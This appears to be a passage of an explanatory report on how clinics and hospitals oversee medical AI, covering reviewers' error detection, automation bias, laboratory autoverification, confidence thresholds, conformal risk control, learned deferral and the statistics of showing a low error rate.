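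Time pressure probably makes reviewers miss more errors. An editorial on Jabbour's experiment, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, expected it to compound the errors that automation bias causes. Proper checking is slow. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that mistakes in AI drafts can create extra work for doctors. A physician with 40 drafts waiting can approve a faulty one in seconds, whereas correcting it means opening the record and rewriting the reply.

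Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than reviewers spend on a routine renewal, and still did much worse when the advice was faulty.

*For the record* points out that omissions are difficult to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A wrong dose on a renewal is visible on the screen, but there may be nothing there to suggest that a blood test is overdue. Omissions are also common. In the hospital cases of *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, omitted time-critical actions were the most frequent kind of failure, at 42%.

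Human review can work very well in the right conditions. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers probably do better when they can compare the text with a recording or their own memory of the conversation, which a physician reviewing a renewal for a patient she has never met cannot do.

### After the reviewer notices

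Noticing an error is enough if the physician can correct it herself, as she can with a wrong dose. But some systems make a series of decisions about the same patient, and the reviewer sends a faulty decision back for the system to reconsider. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* tested how AI systems respond to such oversight. The researchers replayed hospital admissions and teaching cases to several systems, stopped each case at the system's first serious error, and continued it with different kinds of feedback. They drafted the corrections in advance, so the experiment did not measure how often a human would have noticed the error.

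Physicians and other annotators with clinical backgrounds rated 150 of these errors. The error was gone at the next decision in 24.8% of cases when the feedback only rejected the decision and asked for another, and in 73.6% when it stated the problem, the right action and the reason. A full correction worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured form, so the content seems to matter more than the format.

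Even a full correction often failed to make the patient safe. A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two decisions after 30.2% of full corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections. One possible reason is that the system kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it outdated. Only 39.6% of the fully corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new danger. If a reviewer noticed a third of such errors and wrote a full correction every time, roughly 13% of all the errors would end that way, and the share would probably be lower at a hospital where reviewers can only reject outputs.

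### Loss of unaided skill

Working with AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers looked at 1,443 procedures performed without AI, and eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a 6% decline in detection after doctors had grown used to the software. Some experts suspect fatigue contributed, because the total number of procedures had risen. The study can't rule this out because it did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI.

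eWeek describes the result as automation bias, but the doctors had no suggestion in front of them to accept. Loss of skill is a separate problem, and it matters most if an organisation reduces review and later has to restore it. Suppose the clinics stop full review and their physicians spend two years seeing only the requests that the system holds and a small sample of approvals. If the system's error rate then rises, the clinics can put every approval back in the physicians' queue within a day. They cannot assume that the physicians will catch 60% of the errors just because they did so during the calibration period. Some may have left, and their replacements may never have handled renewals without the system.

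Skill at checking medical records may not fade in the same way as skill at spotting growths during a colonoscopy, so the colonoscopy figure can't be assumed to apply to prescribing. As a precaution, the clinics could have each physician handle 20 renewals a month without the AI. This would take each physician an hour a month, at three minutes per renewal, and would show whether their unaided performance was getting worse.

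### Price's argument against relying on the clinician

Given results like these, some scholars think that health systems should stop depending on clinicians to catch AI errors. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes this case in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

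1. Medical AI has flaws that someone must catch. One algorithm learned to detect pneumonia partly from features of the hospital where its developers trained it, and failed at other hospitals. Unrepresentative data can also make a system less accurate for minority groups.
2. Regulators and hospitals leave much of this work to the clinician who uses the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation and apply their own judgement. Hospitals can test systems themselves, but many smaller ones lack the staff and expertise.
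3. Clinicians often cannot do the work. Many know little about how AI fails, automation bias affects even those who know more, and heavy workloads leave little time for careful checking.
4. Policymakers should therefore develop forms of oversight that do not depend on individual clinicians.

In the short term, Price would give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI systems under minimal supervision, since they might be used where medical expertise is scarce, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. He sees this partly as a matter of access. Michigan Law reports his view that clinicians are often "unavailable, ineffective, or both". Requiring a physician to review every output does little to help a clinic that has no physician to spare.

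The experiments support a weaker version of the third premise than the conclusion needs. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is unreliable but still worth having when an error could kill someone. Halving the detection rate from 60% to 30% doubles the error probability at which a review breaks even, but for the antiarrhythmic in the earlier example, that probability would still be only about one in 3,000. Price's argument is stronger when errors do moderate harm, or when reviewers overturn many correct outputs, as the dermatology physicians did.

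Under his alternative, experts audit a random sample. They can miss errors for the same reasons as other reviewers, although they will have fewer cases and more time for each.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen share Price's doubts about simply adding a clinician, but think organisations can make human review work. According to Duke Health's summary of their commentary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. They want organisations to plan for these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

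The conditions help identify review arrangements that are bound to fail. A physician with 30 seconds per renewal has too little time, and one who reviews prescriptions only after they take effect may be unable to prevent harm. Meeting all four conditions may still not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had AI training, plenty of time and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT, yet its faulty advice lowered their scores. They may not have met all four conditions, however, because a general course on AI does not provide knowledge of a particular system. The traffic-light trial gives this explanation some support, since physicians did better when they knew how accurate ChatGPT was and which recommendations looked doubtful.

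Google's g-AMIE, the system described earlier that interviews patients and leaves all medical advice to a physician, is an example of AI designed for human review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a randomised study with 60 simulated consultations. The overseeing physicians had at least five years' experience and had supervised colleagues before. On a review screen called the "clinician cockpit", they saw the full conversation beside the AI's notes. They could edit its diagnosis and plan, and could arrange a follow-up consultation instead of sending its message. Final decisions were better when g-AMIE had done the interview than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians had done it under the same restrictions. Oversight also took less time than full consultations had in earlier work.

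However, the final decisions combined the AI's work with the physician's. They could have been good because the physicians corrected many mistakes or because there were few to correct, so their quality doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the physicians caught. The patients were actors, and the authors say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because the restrictions did not match their normal practice.

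### How to measure a reviewer

A hospital that wants to know its detection rate might start with the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, because its software probably records this already. But very different detection rates can produce the same override rate. Suppose physicians review 1,000 approvals in each of two clinics and never overturn a correct one. If they catch all 20 errors in the first clinic and 20 of 100 in the second, the override rate is 2% in both, although the detection rate is 100% in the first and 20% in the second.

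| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 7 | 60 |
| Approvals the physicians change | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Detection rate | 86% | 10% |
| Wrong approvals that reach patients | 1 | 54 |

A high rate of physician agreement with the AI can't by itself justify less review. Clinic A has a good system and attentive physicians, while Clinic B has a much worse system and physicians who hardly look at what they approve, yet both would report 99.4% agreement. To tell the clinics apart, someone has to find out how many errors the physicians missed.

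One way to measure the detection rate is to plant errors, as Biro and Qazi did. The clinics would add approvals they know are wrong to the physicians' normal queue and count how many the physicians catch. The software must stop any planted error a physician misses from reaching a pharmacy. If the clinics plant 50 errors and the physicians catch 30, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions, because physicians may be good at catching wrong doses and poor at noticing overdue tests. Planting too many errors also changes the detection rate the clinics are trying to measure. Ten a month would double the number of wrong approvals in the queue, and physicians who know that some errors are tests may pay more attention than usual.

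A blind second reading uses real errors instead. Another physician decides the same cases without seeing what the AI or the first physician decided. If the second physician finds five wrong approvals and the first had caught three of them, the first physician's detection rate is about 60%. If the first physician caught six errors in total, there were probably about ten. This assumes that the errors the second physician finds are no easier for the first to catch than any others. In practice, both will tend to miss the same obscure errors, so the true detection rate is probably lower than the estimate.

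The two physicians may also disagree about whether something is an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated whether each of the same 50 AI errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinics would need a third physician to settle such disagreements, or they would count differences of opinion as missed errors.

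The clinics can also ask the physician to record her own decision before she sees the AI's, as Chanda and colleagues did. This shows how often she abandons a right answer after seeing the AI's and how often she rejects a correct one from the AI, which planted errors alone would not reveal. It saves no time, because she has to make every decision herself, so it is practical only for a fraction of cases. It may also make her more reluctant to change her mind than in ordinary review, where "approve" is on the screen from the start. But it gives the clinics a running record of how well each physician decides without help, so they can see any loss of skill before they need to bring full review back.

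## Choosing cases for review by a threshold

Once a clinic stops reviewing every output, it needs a way to decide which to release and which to send to a human. Hospital laboratories have done this for years with fixed rules and no AI, a practice they call autoverification.

### Fixed rules in the laboratory

Autoverification software releases a test result to the clinician if the result breaks none of the laboratory's rules. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies all the rules at once and sends any result that breaks a rule to a specialist, with a note of which rule it broke.

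The first kind of rule sets range limits. For most tests, the laboratory widened the normal range by the measurement error it considers tolerable. Other laboratories derive the limits from their own patients. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory that calculated percentiles from six years of thyroid results and then reviewed them with hormone specialists.

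The second kind, called a delta check, compares the result with the patient's last one. Some change is normal, because analysers are not perfectly consistent and people's blood varies from day to day. The software holds a result if it differs from one in the past 90 days by more than the reference change value:

RCV = Z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

Here CV_A is the analyser's variation, CV_W is the normal variation within one person, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. If the analyser varies by 3% and the person by 4%, the limit is 1.96 × 1.41 × 5%, or about 14%. In Çanakkale the limit is 5% for sodium, which the body keeps very steady, and 95% for C-reactive protein, which rises steeply in an infection.

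The software also holds results when the analyser raises a flag, for example because the sample has clotted, or when a routine quality-control test fails. Consistency rules detect combinations of results that make no sense. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be the larger of the two. A very high potassium with a low calcium suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample.

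The system released 71% of results automatically, but only 21% of sample tubes needed no specialist review. A tube is usually used for several tests, and a specialist has to step in if any one result is held. A clinic that plans to save physicians' time should therefore count how many patients, as well as how many outputs, still need review. The median time to release fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones.

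Laboratories test the rules thoroughly before relying on them. Çinpolat describes a validation that lasted about six months and covered some 1.3 million results. It included simulated values on both sides of every limit and deliberately spoiled samples. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, the Croatian guidance, requires laboratories to check every rule while the software is blocked from releasing any results. There can be many rules to check. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital with 359 rules for 60 tests.

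Rules like these would help with prescription renewals too. A delta check could compare the requested dose with the most recent prescription in the record, whoever wrote it. It would have held the renewal for review in the case of the man whose cardiologist had halved his lisinopril, whatever the AI's confidence. But rules catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. If a nurse swaps the labels on samples from two healthy patients, both sets of results may look normal and pass.

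### Checking a confidence score

A score can be used for cases that no written rule covers, but the clinics first need to know how far they can trust it. The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. Analysts group outputs by confidence and plot the share that were right in each group against the group's average confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the system is overconfident.

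Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total.

The ECE can be misleading when errors are rare. The badly calibrated renewal system from earlier scored 800 approvals at 99.9% and 65 at 97%. Physicians found eight errors in the first group, so 99.0% were right, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. They found two in the second, so the gap was under 0.1 points. The ECE is only about 0.8 percentage points, even though the first group contained ten times as many errors as its scores implied. For decisions about review, the clinics should compare the number of errors expected in each group with the number found.

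The ECE also does not measure how well the scores rank cases. The earlier system that scored every approval at 90%, and was right 90% of the time, has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot help anyone choose which approvals to read.

### The reject rule

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold is the break-even probability. The clinics release an output only if its estimated chance of being wrong is below that threshold, and otherwise send it to a physician. Computer scientists call this a reject rule because the system does not decide the referred cases itself.

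For the three drugs in the earlier table, the system would need to be at least 91.7% confident to renew ordinary vitamin D without review, 99.67% for levothyroxine and 99.983% for the antiarrhythmic. At 99% confidence, it would renew vitamin D without review but send a levothyroxine renewal to a physician.

Poor calibration undermines the rule. If all 800 approvals scored at 99.9% were for levothyroxine, the clinics would release every one, even though 1% of them are wrong, three times the break-even probability. For the antiarrhythmic, calibration is also hard to check, because only one approval in 6,000 is wrong at its threshold. The clinics would need tens of thousands of reviewed approvals with similar scores to learn whether those scores can be trusted. Until they have them, it makes sense to review every antiarrhythmic renewal.

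The choice of threshold also sets the reviewers' workload. Analysts can compare thresholds by plotting the error rate against the share of outputs released. To draw this curve, they rank outputs from riskiest to safest and count the errors on each side of every possible threshold. In the following example, 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check.

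| Riskiest outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Error rate among released outputs | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.63% | 7.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.25% | 5.2 |
| 500 | 9 | 0.20% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | – | 4 |

Full review corrects six errors and leaves four. If physicians read only the riskiest 200 outputs, they see eight errors and correct 4.8. That leaves 5.2 errors, of which 3.2 are in outputs they read and two are in outputs they didn't. They therefore do a fifth of the work and correct 80% as many errors as full review. Reading the next 300 outputs would correct only 0.6 more errors.

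These figures depend on how well the score ranks outputs by risk. If it does no better than chance, the 200 outputs ranked riskiest contain two errors, physicians correct 1.2, and 8.8 remain, so physicians get only a fifth of the benefit of reviewing every output. A score can do worse than chance if, for example, it mostly reflects how sharp the patient's photograph is, while most errors come from old bottles that patients photographed clearly. The 200 outputs ranked riskiest might then contain one error or none.

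The detection rate may also change. In the short queue, one output in 25 is wrong instead of one in 100, and physicians have five times as long to check each one. If they caught 75% of the errors in the queue, they would correct six, as many as under full review. But outputs that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If physicians caught only 40%, 6.8 errors would remain. The clinics should measure detection in the short queue rather than reuse the figure from full review.

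### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on last month's outputs may have worked partly by luck. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that allows for this and comes with a guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The clinics choose the highest acceptable risk, α. Here α is 0.3%, meaning that at most three outputs in 1,000 may be both wrong and released without review.
2. They collect n outputs for which they know the right answer.
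3. For each possible threshold, they count k, the number of those outputs that were wrong and that the threshold would have released.
4. They choose the threshold that releases the most outputs while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) at or below α.

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen output as if it were a released error. With 1,000 outputs, k can be at most 2, so in the example above the clinics would review the riskiest 200. At an α of 0.1%, k would have to be zero, and the clinics would have to keep reviewing until they had covered all ten errors. With this much data, no threshold that releases anything can meet an α below 1 in 1,001.

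The method guarantees that the chance of the next output being both wrong and released is at most α. This holds however the AI works, even if the scores aren't calibrated. It does assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case was equally likely to come at any place in the sequence. That assumption fails if the clinics add a new drug, take over another practice's patients or install a software update.

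Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over many possible calibration samples and many patients, so one clinic's threshold may be worse than promised, and the risk for patients over 80 may be well above α. The limit is also a percentage of all outputs, including those sent for review. If the clinics release 80% of outputs, up to 0.375% of the released ones may be wrong. The method also counts only the errors that physicians noticed when they established the right answers. If they noticed 60% of the errors, the real limit is closer to 0.5% than 0.3%.

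### Learning when to defer

The reject rule depends mainly on how likely the AI is to be wrong. But sending a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right about it. Learned deferral uses data to estimate how likely each is to be right. The best-known example in medicine is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2023.

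Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, left the diagnostic AI unchanged and used only its confidence scores. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases with three facts about each: the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis.
2. Divide the cases into four groups by true diagnosis and clinicians' verdict, and estimate how the AI's scores are distributed in each.
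3. Smooth the four distributions, because there are few cases of disease and the raw counts are erratic.
4. Use them to calculate, for every score, whether the clinicians or the AI would do better, given a chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms.
5. For a new case, use the AI's reading if its score falls where the AI does better, and otherwise send the case to the clinicians.

The smoothing matters because many thresholds can perform equally well on a small data set, and a simple search gives no reason to prefer one over another.

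The researchers tuned the system on British mammograms, including 12,169 cases, with 243 cancers, to fit the deferral rule. They then tested it on records from 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the British programme, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC could refer cases to these readers, it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. A different setting instead raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%.

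For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. The researchers showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved results with the other two. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a product's confidence score will be useful for sorting cases.

These results came from old records in which the clinicians' verdicts were already known, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Clinicians who received only the cases that CoDoC flagged as difficult might have performed differently.

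Later systems have followed the same approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments when grading liver scarring. But learned deferral does not always help. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Ordinary learned deferral was also right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

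The researchers then added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human. The result warrants some caution because the researchers merged the radiologists into a single average reader, and two larger tests used simulated AI guidance. Their best model also did as well when given only the type of finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, as when also given the AI's output. On these data, a fixed list of which reader to trust for each finding might have been enough.

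*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language-model system that hands over uncertain cases with a written summary of the reasons for and against a diagnosis. Given how often a convincing citation led physicians to accept a wrong answer, such a summary could mislead reviewers as well as help them.

### Five models checking a sixth

Many commercial products give only a yes or no, so a hospital has no score to set a threshold on. The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, runs outside the product and produces a score. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

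They trained five models of different designs on up to 18,370 public scans. Each model reads the same scan as the commercial product and makes its own decision about whether there is a bleed. The confidence score is the percentage of the five models that agree with the product. When the product reports a bleed, agreement of 40% or less is a signal for the radiologist to be less confident than usual. When it reports no bleed, only agreement of 0% is. In either case, agreement of 100% is a reason for more confidence.

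On 2,919 scans, the commercial product and the five models gave these results:

| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

If radiologists looked again at every scan with any disagreement, they would review 45% of scans and see 77% of the product's errors. The test set was unusually hard because 45% of the patients had a bleed, compared with about 17% at the researchers' hospital.

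The benefit depended on how common bleeding was. The researchers compared the gain in accuracy from reviewing flagged scans with the rate of false alarms, meaning flags on scans that the product had read correctly. For "bleed" readings, the gain exceeded the false alarm rate at every rate of bleeding they tried. For "no bleed" readings in a population where 5% had a bleed, accuracy rose by 0.41% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%, which the researchers considered a poor trade.

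It looks better when harm is considered. Those figures imply roughly three or four needless reviews for each missed bleed that the radiologist finds, and a missed brain bleed does far more harm than a few extra reviews. But the study assumed that radiologists always read flagged scans correctly, so the true number of reviews per bleed would be somewhat higher.

The method also has practical drawbacks. A hospital needs labelled scans to train the five models for each new task. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably in part because the training data underrepresented some groups.

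### Why a language model's own confidence is a weak signal

When a language model is asked how sure it is, the number it gives may not match how often it is right, because it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer. Another possible signal is token probability, the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. This largely reflects how predictable the wording is, so a common diagnosis in a standard phrase can get a high probability whether or not it fits the patient.

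Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They used a small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The model questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. It was right in 84.0% of 551 cases, which were built from real hospital records and covered seven common acute conditions. The researchers then compared different measures of confidence by checking how accurate the most confident half of the diagnoses was under each one.

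| Measure of confidence | Right among the top half |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 89.8% |
| Agreement between five runs | 98.9% |
| Evidence sufficiency score | 98.9% |

The scores that the model stated outright were also often tied. When the researchers asked it to rate the evidence in each case from 0 to 1, it gave more than 60% of cases either 1.0 or 0.95. A threshold meant to release half the cases therefore fell in the middle of a large tie. With a target of 98% accuracy, the share of cases the system could release ranged from 40% to 60%, depending only on how the researchers broke the ties. They also cite work from 2024 and 2025 which found that language models' stated confidence in their answers was badly calibrated.

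Running the model five times worked much better, because an answer that changes from run to run is probably unreliable. In one case of gallbladder inflammation, the first run wrongly diagnosed biliary colic, a milder problem, and the other four were right. However, five runs take five times as much computing, and a patient may not have time to wait for them.

A second model can check the outputs instead, as in the traffic light that helped physicians resist the errors planted in ChatGPT's answers. But the second model is not always the better one. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a smaller model could pass doubtful texts to a large language model. In detecting adverse drug events, the large model scored 0.765 and the smaller one 0.911, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. Passing every doubtful text to the large model could easily have made the results worse.

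### Evidence sufficiency and its three tiers

The third measure in the table is based on the evidence alone. When the model is ready to diagnose, the software removes the model's reasoning and proposed diagnosis so that persuasive but mistaken reasoning cannot influence the score. The same model then rates how sufficient the remaining facts, such as symptoms and test results, are for a diagnosis, on five levels from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient".

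The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each of five levels, rather than having it write an answer. It corrects these probabilities for any built-in preference for particular levels, which it measures by giving the model empty or meaningless text. It then multiplies the corrected probabilities by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from the lowest level to the highest, and adds the results. If the corrected probabilities are 10% for the middle level, 30% for the next and 60% for the highest, the score is 0.05 + 0.225 + 0.6, or 0.875. No two of the 551 cases received the same score.

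Qiu and colleagues built a gate around this score. A hospital first runs the system on 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses and sets the threshold so that the top half would be released. It then tests three tiers in order:

1. If a single run is accurate enough among the released cases, the hospital uses single runs.
2. If not, it tests agreement between five runs in the same way.
3. If that fails too, clinicians review everything.

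"Accurate enough" means that the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is at least 95%. The researchers calculate it with the Wilson formula, which remains usable when errors are few or absent:

lower bound = [p + z²/2m − z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

Here m is the number of released cases, p is the share of them that were right, and z is 1.645. With no errors, the hospital needs at least 52 released cases to pass. With 150 released cases, it can pass with at most three errors.

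The researchers simulated the gate 200 times on each set of cases, using part of the data for the test and the rest to check whether the decision was right. On the 551 acute cases, single runs passed in 98% of simulations. On 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, where the diagnoses are easier to confuse, the gate moved on to five runs in 82.5% of simulations. On 274 cases from many specialties, only 55% of the top half were right, and the gate always sent every case to clinicians, even after the researchers lowered the target to 90% and tried two stronger models. In at most 3.5% of simulations across the main tests, the gate approved a tier that then missed the target.

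The ranking worked well on the acute cases, leaving only three of the 88 wrong diagnoses in the released half. The other 85 were among the 275 cases for review, so the model was wrong in nearly one in three of the cases clinicians would see. The researchers recommend hiding the model's diagnosis from clinicians by default, because automation bias would be especially harmful when so many of the diagnoses are wrong.

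The 95% target is harder to defend. At an error rate of 5% and the earlier detection rate of 60%, skipping a three-minute review is justified only if an error does less than about 33 units of harm, which is less than the harm of a few days of nausea. If a review took 15 minutes, the limit would rise to 167 units, but a missed appendicitis can still do much more harm than that. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, the gate sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of simulations on both acute sets, because 300 local cases were too few to prove such high accuracy.

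The study also has not yet shown that the gate works in practice. Its patients were simulated, and the same small model judged whether the diagnoses were right, although its verdicts matched a larger model's in 99.5% of the acute cases.

### Errors that no threshold flags

A threshold can send an error to a human only if something about the case looks doubtful. In the brain-bleed study, the five models fully agreed with the product on 138 wrong readings. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were bleeds that the product and all five models missed, most of them very faint or easy to mistake for something else. No agreement threshold short of reviewing everything would have flagged them. The radiologist would also have had a reason to look less carefully after seeing full agreement on "no bleed".

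Running the same model several times can fail in the same way. Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on 181 patients with one of two kinds of liver cancer. With complete records, 98.9% of the diagnoses in the released half were right. The figure fell to 94.5% without the radiologists' written conclusions, and to 84.6% without any imaging reports. Some of the patients in the released half repeatedly received the same wrong diagnosis because all five runs lacked the same information.

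The approval for the man with the halved dose, which scored 99%, is similar. Five more runs would read the same old label, and so would a second model that saw only the photograph. Only a checker with a different source, such as the pharmacy's record or the cardiologist's note, could catch the error. When clinics add a second check, using different information probably matters more than using a different model.

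Some confident errors will get past any check clinics devise. Physicians who read only the cases below the threshold never see these errors, and the system may appear to improve only because nobody is checking the cases above it. Clinics that use a threshold therefore also need to review a random sample of the released cases.

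## What a period of full review can prove

Before clinics can let a threshold choose which cases physicians read, they have to decide, based on the calibration period, that physicians no longer need to read them all. To apply a condition such as Utah's requirement of demonstrated safety, someone has to state it as a numerical claim, such as "fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error". Whether the calibration period supports that claim depends on how many cases physicians reviewed and how they established which outputs were wrong.

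### No serious errors in 250 cases

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The system may never make one, or it may make them rarely and these 250 happened to contain none. If each renewal independently has a chance p of containing a serious error, the chance that n renewals contain none is (1 − p)^n.

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible value of p to be the one at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

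p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 renewals this is 1.2%, or about one in 84. With more than 30 cases, 3/n gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

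| Renewals reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A serious error that happens once in 1,000 renewals would therefore have a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, it would then affect about 12 patients a year. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, the clinics need about 3,000 renewals without a serious error. If physicians find one serious error, the 3 in the shortcut becomes 4.7, and the clinics need about 4,700 renewals.

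The number of cases should depend on how much harm an error does. In the earlier example of three drugs, review broke even at an error rate of 8.3% for ordinary vitamin D, 0.33% for levothyroxine and 0.017% for the antiarrhythmic. To show that the error rate is below those levels, the clinics would need about 35, 900 and 18,000 renewals without an error. If 20 of their 1,000 monthly renewals are for the antiarrhythmic, they would need 75 years to reach 18,000.

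These limits also apply only to errors that physicians notice. If physicians catch 60% of serious errors and find none in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 5,000 cases with none found.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If an error does 200 units of harm, review breaks even at an error rate of 0.83%, so clinics that put the 1.2% limit into the formula would review every case. But even someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would, after 250 clean cases, estimate the rate at only about 0.4%, which is below the break-even rate.

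The paper's advice is to use all available information. If another group of clinics had found no serious errors in 2,000 similar renewals, these clinics could count them in full and get a limit of 0.13%, or count them at a quarter weight and get 0.4%. That is reasonable, but the choice of weight can decide whether the system passes, and the developer benefits from a high one. The clinics should fix the weight before the period starts and also report the limit from their own data alone.

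### Agreement and correctness

Clinics often know how often their physicians agree with the system. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 outputs, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If they agree with 950 of 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. Reviewing more cases makes the agreement rate more precise, but it doesn't show how often the system is right, which is what clinics want to know.

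Physicians see the AI's answer first, so some of their agreement comes from automation bias. They also differ in how strict they are. If one physician accepts 88% of the approvals and another accepts 98%, the clinics' agreement rate depends on who is on duty.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows that two tests can agree and both be wrong. In its example, 220 people have a new test and an imperfect older one, and the best available method establishes who has the condition. The two tests agree on 211 people (95.9%), but both are wrong about seven of them. In the nine disagreements, the new test is right eight times and wrong once. Somebody who investigated only the disagreements would therefore find just one of the new test's eight errors.

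A high overall rate can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. In another of the guidance's examples, a new test agrees with an older one on 96.5% of 572 people, but on only 40 of the 59 who tested positive on the older one. The mix of patients also affects the rate. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy people in the 220-person example without changing the tests, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while agreement on positives falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. A renewal system's agreement rate could likewise rise if it took on more healthy patients with stable doses.

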